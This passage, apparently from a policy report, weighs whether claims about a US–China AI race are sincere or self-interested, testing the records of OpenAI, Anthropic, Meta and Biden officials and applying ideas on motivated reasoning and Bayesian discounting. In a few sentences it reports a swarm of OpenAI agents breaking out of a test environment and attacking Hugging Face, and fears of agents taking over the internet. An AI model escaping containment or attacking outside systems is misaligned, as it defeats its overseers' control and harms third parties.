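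Chen's remedies would give agencies like his more to do. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that he called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks. In April he had used the war between Iran and the American and Israeli forces to argue that security work should move from reacting to threats to "proactive shaping", according to Trivium China (2026). StratNews Global reported that he also wants his ministry to become more technologically advanced.

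China Policy's *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan* describes how the party has steadily expanded what it treats as a security matter, which now includes technology, data and energy. This has already given the party's National Security Commission more influence over all three. The army also stands to gain because, according to Janes, the five-year plan prioritizes AI and unmanned systems in war.

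Some of the dangers Chen describes are real. OpenAI and Anthropic say their models can find software flaws, which would worry any competent security minister. His ministry publishes no budget, so how much money it has gained is unknown.

### What state media make of American race talk

*WIRED*'s report that an American nonprofit was paying influencers to warn about China was useful to Chinese state media. In June 2026 People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, repeated the report, including the price of about $5,000 per TikTok video. It also cited the American intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, a congressional hearing and a government evaluation of DeepSeek's models, and concluded that the United States had built a "comprehensive chain" of alarm about China.

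*WIRED*'s reporting supports the claim about the influencers. It does not show that intelligence analysts and the nonprofit's donors were working together, and People's Daily Online offers little evidence of this beyond the similarity of their messages. The article acknowledges that the competition is "indeed intense", and American critics also make its charge of "threat inflation". But it does not mention that China courts influencers too. *The New York Times* reported in 2021 that Chinese state media and local governments had paid for foreign video makers to travel around the country.

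Global Times, which belongs to People's Daily, treated the American slowdown proposals of September 2026 in much the same way. Its article *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) concludes that Dario Amodei and other executives wanted to keep their dominance of the market. It points out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans to go public, and that Anthropic had just committed to buying huge amounts of computing power, including more than $100 billion worth from Amazon over ten years. A Fudan University researcher argues that safety audits would burden small companies more than large ones.

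These are reasonable objections, and the reporters could quote an American, David Sacks, who called the proposal "a regulatory capture". But every Chinese analyst in the article agrees with its conclusion. The article also promotes Chinese open models, which it says accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Amodei had asked for tighter chip controls and action against Chinese companies that copy American models. Global Times treats these requests as evidence of his motives, but they also give Chinese companies a strong reason to want his proposal to fail.

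Qi's article in the same newspaper two days earlier contains a similar set of expert opinions. Both articles repeat, almost word for word, a foreign ministry spokesman's warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". That is good evidence of the official line, but not of a consensus among Chinese experts. The articles are also in English and written mainly for foreigners, so they don't show what Chinese readers learn about the slowdown.

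### A DeepSeek engineer and the safety advocates

A personal essay about the race by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, attracted wide attention that same month. He published it on his blog on 13 September, and Irene Zhang translated parts of it for the newsletter ChinaTalk (Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Liu writes kernels, the small programs that make AI run efficiently on chips, and he expected AI to match him at this within a year. He kept working because other companies' models would end his career even if he stopped, so he felt he had to join "the cruel arms race", which in this passage is between companies rather than countries.

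Liu then wrote that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent but thinks Liu probably saw it as a fair answer to Amodei's accusations against the Chinese system.

Liu was making something close to the strong race claim, except that he fears Amodei's company will gain a lasting lead, while Amodei fears the Chinese government will. Liu's solution, cheap and open AI for everyone, is also what his employer offers. But he gained little from telling readers that his own skill was about to become worthless, so he probably meant what he wrote.

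One engineer's blog post is weak evidence of Chinese policy. By 18 September, DeepSeek had neither supported Liu nor asked him to remove the post. State-owned Yicai and other news outlets had covered it sympathetically, and most commenters agreed with him, though people who comment on a popular post are a poor sample of the industry.

Zhang also observes that political analysts in Beijing explain American policy through company finances and polls. They look for a coordinated plot against China and often miss how sincerely Americans hold their beliefs. American critics of the race narrative can make the same mistake.

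Other Chinese experts want more cooperation on safety. In July 2025 Chinese and Western scientists in Shanghai called for international limits on dangerous AI behaviour. They included Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". Her firm's work depends partly on such engagement, so she too has an interest in how AI development is framed.

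American rhetoric may also weaken these people at home. Samm Sacks was at a meeting in Shanghai when the White House released *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. A Chinese participant said its opening words, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards. An official who wants to delay a risky product can expect colleagues to ask why China should slow down when Washington has announced it intends to win. Sacks's account is second-hand and the participant is anonymous, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. China has still continued to regulate its AI companies.

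Foreigners can also overestimate how much Chinese officials agree with Western safety researchers. China Media Project, which studies Chinese political language, urges caution about claims that the two sides' views on safety are converging. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. When a company signs a pledge on AI *anquan*, it may be promising to prevent accidents, stop hackers or keep forbidden political content out of its models' answers.

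### Censors, translators and missing accounts

Liu broke off a sentence about communism because he worried that censors would block it. His attack on Anthropic stayed online, but censors might have removed an equally harsh attack on Beijing's chip policy. That few Chinese engineers publicly attack the policy therefore does not show that they like it.

Translation can make Chinese officials sound more aggressive than they were, or less. The five-year plan's "unconventional measures" become "extraordinary measures" in the CRS briefing and in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), which sounds more like wartime powers. The Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI", so a promise to explore it isn't necessarily a plan to build superintelligence.

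Even Mao's rejection of the race is ambiguous. In the Chinese text in 新京报's *全球人工智能竞赛进入"中美争霸"？* (2026), she says AI should not slide towards *jingzheng duikang*. This can mean "competition and confrontation" or "competitive confrontation", and only the first meaning rejects competition itself. The summary attached to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) uses "competition and confrontation", but the article itself uses "contest and rivalry".

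The largest gap in the evidence on China is in financial records. Much of what outsiders know about the American promoters of the race narrative comes from lobbying reports, donor lists and tax returns. China has no public register of lobbyists. Some technology executives sit in the national legislature or its advisory body and publish proposals there, but outsiders cannot see what they ask for in private meetings with ministers.

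Company accounts are the best substitute. Huawei is not listed on a stock exchange but publishes annual accounts. Those for 2022 showed about 6.5 billion yuan ($950 million) in government grants, or 1% of its revenue. That figure would not include cheap land, discounted electricity for its customers, or orders from data centres that may no longer buy from Nvidia.

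## How to judge whether alarm about China is sincere

Lobbying records and company accounts can show who gained from the race narrative, but not whether people such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei believed it. However, someone who fears China will sometimes behave differently from someone who only pretends to, and outsiders can look for those differences.

### Five tests and their limits

Private statements are the most direct evidence of belief. If the chief executive of Halden, the imaginary company that wanted households to pay for its grid connection, is afraid that China will win, he has probably said so to colleagues as well as legislators. If his emails are only about the $200 million, his warning was probably a sales pitch. But outsiders usually see private statements only after a leak or a lawsuit, and whoever released them chose which ones to release.

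Another test is whether the message stays the same when the speaker's interest changes. Suppose the legislature decides to beat China by taxing data centres to build power lines. If a chief executive whose company runs data centres keeps warning about China even though the warnings now cost him money, he probably means them. Nvidia's Jensen Huang did badly on this test when he said China would win and within hours said it was "nanoseconds behind". But people also change their message because the facts have changed, and a speaker whose interest never changes can repeat the same message for years without showing that he is sincere.

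Sacrifices are harder to fake than statements. A sacrifice is good evidence that someone's alarm about China is sincere if it is large for that person and brings them no hidden benefit. There is no such evidence for Halden, who made no sacrifices.

Another test is whether the requested policies would address the threat. Shifting Halden's bill to four million households doesn't connect the data centre any sooner, so it is an odd response to a Chinese lead. This is a weaker test of honesty, because sincere people often have bad ideas about policy.

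The last test is whether the speaker acts on the belief without being asked. If Halden's boss thinks Chinese spies want his customers' data, he should have locked the server rooms before the hearing, without telling the newspapers. Precautions taken in private are good evidence of sincerity because they aren't meant to impress anyone, but outsiders seldom hear of them.

### OpenAI and the Chinese Manhattan Project

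In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". China's State Council did publish its AI plan that year, so Altman had some reason to think Beijing took AI seriously. But the plan was not a crash programme to build AGI, and no such programme has come to light since.

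The official's judgement deserves some weight, because intelligence officials were better placed than most people to check a rumour about a secret Chinese project. But it is one unnamed person's opinion, and Altman may have believed something he had heard. The meetings were closed to the public, but they don't count as private when judging sincerity, because Altman was talking to people who might have helped him get the money.

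Emails that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI are more useful. In May 2015, before they founded the company, Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In September 2017, the same year Altman warned officials about China, Ilya Sutskever, then a leading scientist at OpenAI, wrote that he and a colleague shared Musk's fear of an AGI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's DeepMind in London. The two sides in the lawsuit chose which emails to publish, and unpublished ones may mention China.

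Altman's public message has changed several times. In June 2023, speaking by video to a conference in Beijing, he praised Chinese researchers and called for cooperation on AI safety. In July 2024 he wrote in *The Washington Post* that the world had to choose between democratic and authoritarian AI. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman suggested Trump and Xi Jinping could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

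The warnings were strongest in 2017, when OpenAI wanted money from Washington, and in 2025, when it wanted electricity, copyright protection and relief from state laws. That timing looks suspicious, but the facts were changing too. By March 2025 DeepSeek had released a model close to the best American ones. In the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Altman could sincerely have become more afraid of China after DeepSeek's release and more interested in a deal after the attack. The 2017 claim is harder to defend this way, because China had produced nothing comparable by then.

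OpenAI's early security is also hard to reconcile with fear of China. A hacker got into the company's internal messaging system in early 2023. *The New York Times* reported the next year that executives had told staff but not the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI employee who later wrote *Situational Awareness*, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says the memo was part of the reason, which OpenAI denies.

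A company that thought it was racing China for control of the future would presumably have wanted such a memo. OpenAI did tighten its security in 2025, after accusing DeepSeek of copying its models, but by then it was also protecting its revenue.

### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic has a better record of accepting financial losses for its position on China. It already refused to serve customers inside China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere whose majority owners are based there. Chhabra (2025) told senators that no other leading AI developer had done this. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the ban would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic was then taking in about $5 billion a year, so a loss of $250 million would have been 5% of that.

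Few companies give up 5% of their revenue for show, but the ban had some benefits for Anthropic. It made Claude harder for Chinese developers to copy, and it gave Chhabra something to mention to senators three months later when he asked them for chip controls.

The ban is strong evidence of sincerity only if a company that didn't fear China would have been unlikely to impose it. Suppose that four in five companies that feared China would impose such a ban, and that two in five that didn't would do so anyway, for publicity or to hinder rivals. Someone who began with even odds that Anthropic was sincere should then raise them to two to one, or about 67%. If only one in twenty companies that didn't fear China would impose the ban, the odds would rise to sixteen to one. Most of the disagreement about Anthropic is over how likely an insincere company would be to impose the ban, which nobody can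 measure.

Amodei's message about China has hardly changed since 2024. In February 2025, after a summit in Paris, he said in a statement published by Anthropic that democracies had to lead in AI and control the supply of chips. Around the same time, he told the newsletter ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's future depended on how many chips it could get. He kept this position after Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic and throughout the company's dispute with the Pentagon. But Anthropic has benefited from chip controls the whole time, so his interest has always favored them.

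In 2017, when he worked at OpenAI, Amodei warned a Washington audience that a race between countries could lead to safety disasters. He still has that worry, but for most of the years since he founded Anthropic he has put more weight on who wins. He may have changed his mind because AI improved faster than governments learned to cooperate, but he had also become the head of one of the competing companies.

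One good piece of evidence about what Amodei says in private is a message to Anthropic staff that *WIRED* obtained in July 2025. In it, he said the company would seek investment from Gulf states, although this would probably enrich authoritarian rulers. In passing, he opposed chip sales to China for the same reason he gives in public, that authoritarian governments could use AI to dominate others. The message wasn't completely private, because executives know that anything sent to hundreds of employees may leak. It also shows that he will help autocracies, despite disliking it, when the company needs enough money.

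Anthropic's security rules are a partial exception to its good record. The standard it adopted in May 2025 was meant to stop criminals and most other hackers, but not state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Someone who believes China might steal the most important technology in history would want stronger protection. Anthropic argues that no company can keep out a determined state by itself, and it had asked the government for help.

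### The slowdown statements of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In a post reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), Coxon added that many executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express more fear in private. Coxon was writing about AI destroying humanity, not about China, but the post suggests that when executives' public and private statements differ, they may be playing down their fears in public rather than exaggerating them.

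Four days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to slow down. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly controlled agents might do. He feared that a swarm of such agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

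Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access.

Amodei attached conditions to the slowdown because of China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as agreeing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He therefore thought democracies could slow down only by the length of their lead. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that he also wanted to keep the limits on sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China.

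ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the agreements Amodei hoped to reach with China. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both countries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

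The condition about the lead limits how much time a slowdown can gain. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous. If American companies are six months ahead, they can give up six months in total before Chinese companies catch up. Working at two-thirds of their normal speed, they would use up that lead in a year and a half. Gaining two years would require a longer lead, which chip controls might provide, or China's agreement.

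So his request for chip controls fits the threat he describes. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks the rest of the plan does not. He believes making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an international deal is probably essential. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that this matters more than a few months of research.

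China would also be hard to persuade to slow down while it is being denied chips. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. People who make this demand may still be sincere, since negotiators often keep up the pressure while they talk. But someone who wanted agreement above all would probably have offered to ease some restrictions.

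### Support and suspicion

Within a day, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed with Amodei, according to Martin in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Altman called the embedded evaluators a "great idea", said OpenAI would have them too, and welcomed a federal framework for safety. Musk, whose xAI competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, also said development needed to slow down.

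A company risks little by agreeing to slow down if everyone else does. Martin describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would slow down if it could be sure the others would too. But an insincere company could safely make the same promise and wait for the others to refuse. Musk, for example, signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and set up xAI that same month to build such a model.

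Altman did make one sacrifice when he delayed OpenAI's stock-market listing, a decision he attributed to safety. Amodei did not delay Anthropic's. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) concludes that Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Karpf still considers Altman less sincere than Amodei, even though Altman was the one who delayed. One possible defence of this ranking is that it may have been a poor time for OpenAI to go public anyway, since Anthropic was doing better and AI shares fell that week.

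Karpf also complains that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, because the government would require rivals to adopt practices Anthropic already follows. That is true of the proposal on evaluators, but it is weak evidence about sincerity. A company would want its rivals to adopt its safety practices whether it believed they were the best or only wanted to burden those rivals.

People who distrusted Amodei disagreed about what he was trying to do. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman spoke of "fear-mongering". Forlini quotes a professor at the University of Hong Kong who called the essay "self-serving editorializing" meant to preserve a vanishing lead. An analysis from Fudan University describes an earlier Anthropic proposal for a pause, which also depended on other laboratories pausing, as part of the company's long effort to build a reputation for safety. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s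 AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, worried that the plan would help China, while Chinese critics thought it would hold China back. At least one side had therefore misjudged the plan's effect, whatever Amodei's motive.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added sacrifices by Anthropic, which would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one and delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. He still wanted cooperation with China alongside export controls. He also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts this last claim only in part, because he thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

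Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on news of the six-week delay, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter, which cites Reuters. That is a gain of over $70 billion for a company worth more than a trillion dollars, even though a delay should hurt a company in a close race. Shares move for many reasons, and Amodei could not have been sure they would rise. But if investors reward caution, outsiders can no longer treat a delay as a sacrifice. Whether or not the delay hurt Anthropic, it is evidence that Amodei fears uncontrolled AI. It is also slight evidence that he does not fear China, since someone who thought China was about to take the lead would not have stopped for six weeks.

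### Meta's change of mind

Meta is the clearest case of a company whose message about China followed its interests. China blocked Facebook in 2009, and Mark Zuckerberg spent years trying to get it back in. He learned Mandarin and used it to answer questions at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2014. That December he hosted China's chief internet regulator at Facebook's offices and had a book of Xi Jinping's speeches on his own desk. In 2016 he jogged through Tiananmen Square in heavy smog, which Transformer calls a publicity stunt aimed at the Chinese government.

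In April 2018 Zuckerberg told senators that Chinese technology companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat". But Facebook was still trying to enter China. That July it registered a $30 million subsidiary in Hangzhou, though Chinese officials withdrew their approval almost immediately. In a speech at Georgetown University in October 2019, Zuckerberg said that Facebook had never been able to agree with China on the terms for operating there, and warned that Chinese values might come to govern the internet.

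He warned the Senate about China when Congress was considering how to regulate his company and he was still trying to enter the Chinese market. By 2019, he had dealt with Chinese censors for years and had good reason to distrust them, so his defenders can say that he learned from experience. But learning from failure cannot explain the earlier warning.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a director of public policy at Facebook until 2017, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 9 April 2025 that Facebook had briefed Chinese officials on new technologies, including AI, from 2015 to help China outcompete American companies. She also said it had worked with Chinese officials on censorship tools. Meta replied that her testimony was "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims", that Zuckerberg's interest in China had been public for more than a decade, and that the company did not operate its services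 there.

Wynn-Williams spoke under oath and cited internal documents. She had also just published a critical book about Meta, which had fired her. Meta addressed whether it operates in China now, but her most serious claims were about what it had offered to get in. If even part of her account is right, executives were helping Chinese officials understand AI three years before Zuckerberg presented Chinese technology to senators as a threat. Her inside knowledge ends in 2017, so it doesn't show what Meta's leaders believe today.

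Meta has also given up little. Companies based in China bought about $18 billion of its advertising in 2024, or 11% of its revenue, mostly to reach customers in other countries. Meta can warn about China without losing these customers, though selling them advertising does not endanger America. Its American Edge Project was still running advertisements about staying ahead of China in 2025, some of them on Facebook.

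Meta's AI policy was also an odd match for its warnings. The company let anyone download its Llama models, and in 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted one for military use. Zuckerberg had argued that summer that China would probably steal closed models anyway, and that keeping them closed would mainly hurt America and its allies. He may be right, but the argument also suited Meta's strategy at the time, which was to give its models away.

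### What Biden's officials said without their names

Government officials had less money at stake. In January 2025, as the Biden administration was leaving office, Axios reported that "every background conversation" it had with senior officials "came back to China". Transformer, which quotes the report, adds that the officials described every move on AI as an attempt to keep China from getting there first.

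In a background conversation, a reporter may use what an official says but not the official's name. That removes one reason to exaggerate, because nobody gets personal credit for sounding tough. But the officials knew Axios would publish what they said, and even unnamed, they had a policy to defend, the unpopular AI Diffusion Rule they had just issued. Minutes of internal meetings would be better evidence, but those will probably stay secret for years.

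The officials' conduct after leaving office supports the view that they were sincere. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, told *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that AGI was close and that America had to lead, when he no longer had a budget or a rule to defend. Chhabra's message did not change either, though he went to work for Anthropic, which wanted him to repeat it. The chip controls were also a sensible request for someone who believed the strong race claim, but Nvidia and the toolmakers bore their high cost, and the officials gave up very little.

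### The results side by side

The table summarises how each actor does on the five tests. "Gap" means that there is no good public evidence either way.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Biden's officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private statements match public ones | Doubtful: early emails worry about Google | Yes, in one leaked message | Gap since 2017; disputed before | Yes, but only in talks with reporters |
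| Message stays fixed when interest changes | No, though events changed too | Fixed since 2024, but so was its interest | No | Yes, after leaving office |
| Bears costs for its view of China | Gap | Yes, perhaps 5% of revenue in 2025 | No sign of it | Others bore them |
| Requests fit the threat | Some, such as electricity | Chip controls do; the rest is disputed | Poorly | Yes, on the strong race claim |
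| Acts when nobody is asking | Weak early security | Yes, but with publicity | Gap | Gap |

Anthropic and Biden's officials do best, and both hold something close to the strong race claim. Meta does worst. Adding up the cells to get a score would be a mistake because the evidence in them is uneven. A company's contracts and product decisions are easier to document than an official's private opinions, and Anthropic publishes long essays about its reasons while Meta mostly doesn't. A company can also do well on costs because it is rich enough to afford them.

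### How people come to believe what pays them

Passing every test of sincerity would not show that a belief had nothing to do with money. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed many experiments and concluded that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can find reasons that would satisfy a neutral observer. They search harder for evidence that supports those conclusions and hold opposing evidence to a higher standard, without feeling that they are cheating.

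An experiment published in 1995 by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues shows that being assigned a side can bias people's sincere judgments. Pairs of students read the evidence from a real lawsuit about a motorcycle accident and then bargained over a settlement, one as the injured rider and the other as the driver. Before bargaining, each secretly guessed what a judge had awarded and could earn a bonus for accuracy. When students learned their roles before reading the evidence, the riders guessed about $18,500 more than the drivers. When they learned their roles after reading, the difference was about $7,000. Pairs who knew their roles from the start failed to settle in 28% of cases, compared with 6% for the other pairs.

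The students would earn money for guessing correctly and had nobody to deceive, so they presumably believed their guesses. But their roles had affected how they read the file. Evidence about China's intentions is at least as ambiguous as that file. An executive who reads about DeepSeek after founding a rival company is like a student who already knows which side he is on. So is an executive who sells chips to China, or a scholar whose research depends on Chinese visas.

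Selection can make a belief more common among founders, as it can in think tanks, without changing anyone's views. Suppose that 100 talented people could start AI companies, and that 20 of them believe the first country to reach AGI will dominate the world. If 40% of the believers start companies but only 10% of the others do, each group will produce eight founders. Half of the founders will then hold the belief, compared with a fifth of the original 100. Investors and journalists who meet only founders will find the belief very common.

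Aschenbrenner, for example, privately warned OpenAI's board about Chinese spies in 2023, apparently harming his career. He started his investment fund the following year, so it cannot be the origin of his belief. But the fund has made him a much more prominent advocate than an equally sincere researcher whose forecasts made no money. Similarly, companies that want tougher policies on China can hire former officials who already support such policies. According to a *Guardian* report summarised by the Chinese news site Guancha, the large AI companies have recruited senior people from both the Biden and Trump administrations, and the industry's alarm reflects long-held hawkish views as well as economic interest.

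People can also use a sincere belief strategically. Someone who worries about China, cancer, unemployment and runaway AI has to decide which to mention in a ten-minute meeting with a senator, and will probably pick the one that gets results. Altman talked about cooperation to an audience in Beijing and about authoritarian AI to readers in Washington. He could have believed both, so his choice of emphasis is better evidence about his audiences than about how afraid he was.

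Sincerity is even harder to judge in a company, because its employees can have different motives. OpenAI employed Aschenbrenner, who thought it was ignoring Chinese spies, and it employs Chris Lehane, whose job is to persuade officials. An engineer there may work late because she fears that China will get to AGI first, while a colleague may mention China in a letter to Congress only because such letters get answered.

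## Does self-interest discredit claims about a race?

A promoter's profit from the race narrative doesn't prove the narrative false, although critics sometimes argue that it does. China could be racing even if every executive who warned about it were insincere.

The glossary of a McGraw Hill logic textbook defines the genetic fallacy as rejecting a claim because of its origin or history. For example, OpenAI publicised the 429 gigawatts of generating capacity that China added in 2024, and that figure is correct regardless of who repeats it. A related fallacy, the circumstantial ad hominem, is alleging that a person's position rests on self-interest and not on good evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of factory owners whose own studies find that their pollution is within the legal limit. People may dismiss these studies as self-serving even though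 they could still be sound.

### When a motive matters

Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who specialised in fallacies, thought that questions about motive were often fair. In *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, Krabbe and Walton (1993) imagine Wilma telling Bob that reports about acid rain are exaggerated. Bob points out that she is a director of a coal company, which she hasn't mentioned. Krabbe and Walton consider this a good argument because it shifts the burden of proof to Wilma. She might meet it by citing an independent agency that reached the same conclusion. Bob would be wrong to treat her job as a refutation, or to declare that nothing a coal director says can be trusted, which logicians call "poisoning the well".

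Wilma works for a coal company, so she looks biased if she plays down acid rain, and if she calls it a serious problem, people will ask why she works there. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has much the same difficulty. Critics say he warns about China to hold back competitors, and when he warns about AI, they ask why he builds it. Critics who dismiss both warnings exclude someone who knows a great deal about the subject.

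A speaker's motive matters most when listeners can't check a claim themselves. When Sam Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", they had good reason to consider that he was also asking for billions of dollars. OpenAI's electricity figures require less trust because anyone can look them up. But even accurate figures may be selective when the speaker has a stake in the matter, as when OpenAI compared generating capacity instead of actual output.

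### What an interested assertion is worth

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, use Bayes' rule to work out how much a source's reliability should affect belief. The rule is easiest to use with odds:

odds after hearing the claim = odds before × (chance the speaker would say it if true ÷ chance the speaker would say it if false)

Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50% chance that China's government is trying to build AGI. A scholar with nothing to gain tells her that it is. If the scholar would say this 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, the statement is four times as likely if true. The senator's odds therefore rise from even to four to one, a probability of 80%.

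Now suppose the senator hears the same claim from the chief executive of Halden, the imaginary company that wants other people to pay for its grid connection. He would say it 95% of the time whether or not it was true. The ratio is 1, so his statement isn't evidence for or against the claim, and she should still think the probability is 50%.

Most interested speakers fall somewhere between the scholar and Halden's boss. An executive might make the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The ratio of those probabilities is 1.5, so hearing the claim should raise the senator's belief from 50% to 60%. Hearing it from five such executives who had each investigated independently should raise it to about 88%. If all five were repeating the same briefing, the last four would add almost nothing.

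Listeners who learn of a speaker's interest only later should return to what they believed before, but not become more doubtful than that. If an influencer's video raises a viewer's belief in a claim from 50% to 80%, and she then learns that a nonprofit funded by AI investors paid for the video, she should return to 50%. The discovery only removes a reason to believe the claim, even if it feels like evidence against it.

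An assertion counts against a claim only if the speaker is more likely to make it when the claim is false. Requests for money can meet this condition. Suppose Halden would bring up China in 30% of cases where it had a strong ordinary argument for a subsidy and 60% of cases where that argument was weak. Bringing up China would then halve the odds that the company's argument was strong. That is a reason to doubt the subsidy, but it doesn't affect the odds that China is racing.

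By the same rule, a statement against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight. Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who both had money in AI, wrote a paper in 2025 with the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they warned that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of the technology. That warning should carry more weight than Wang's newspaper advertisement about an "AI War", which suited his company.

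Even warnings about AI can benefit the companies that build it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, list ways companies gain from talk of human extinction. It makes their products sound powerful, attracts investors and staff, and may lead to rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. Bristow and colleagues recommend testing contested claims empirically where possible, which is usually more productive than looking for a speaker with nothing to gain.

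### What medicine can teach about the size of the discount

Nobody has measured how often AI executives would warn about China if the warnings were false. The closest evidence comes from the Cochrane review of medical research, which found that sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies.

That figure is hard to turn into a discount on sponsored trials, because the same increase could leave a favourable conclusion just as informative or much less so. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and independent trials reach favourable conclusions about 60% of the drugs that work and 15% of those that don't. A favourable conclusion is then four times as likely for a drug that works, and 37.5% of all conclusions are favourable. Sponsored trials reach favourable conclusions a third more often, or 50% of the time. If sponsorship raised both rates by a third,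 to 80% and 20%, the ratio would still be 4 and doctors would not need to discount sponsored trials. If the whole increase came from drugs that don't work, the rates would be 60% and 40% and the ratio would fall to 1.5.

Trials are also more constrained than speeches, because researchers have to follow a protocol and count what happens to patients. Review articles are a closer comparison, since their authors interpret a large and mixed body of evidence. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews of research on the health effects of passive smoking. Among reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others, so a reader could learn almost nothing from an industry-linked author's conclusion that it was harmless.

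China's intentions are at least as open to interpretation as the research on passive smoking was, so the right discount for self-interested claims about a race is probably closer to the one for tobacco than to the one for drug trials. But Barnes and Bero could compare the industry's authors with many who had no such ties. That comparison is harder for AI, because almost everyone who understands the most advanced systems has a stake in them, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows what it intends.

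### Checking the argument without the speakers

The full argument for favouring a company because of the AI race includes four claims: that Chinese AI is close to American AI, that China's government is trying to build AGI, that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage, and that Washington should therefore grant a particular subsidy or exemption. If someone is 90% sure of the first claim and gives even odds to each of the others, assuming the ones before it are true, the probability that all four are true is only about 11%.

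An 11% chance of losing such a contest could still justify a cheap precaution, such as protecting AI companies from spies. Some policies also make sense if only the weak race claim is true, without AGI or a lasting victory. But a company's case for billions of dollars based on the strong race claim depends on all four being true.

The claim that Chinese AI is close to American AI is the easiest to check, because evaluators can test a Chinese model and look up when an American model first reached the same score. A Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, Axios reported in May 2026. Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, put the gap at two to three months that spring.

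Each of these estimates suits its source, since the department belongs to an administration that likes to say America is ahead, and Graylin wants looser export controls. American companies may also have stronger models they have not released. Still, even the department put America's lead at less than a year. The claim that the countries are close is therefore well supported, and it doesn't depend on trusting an American executive.

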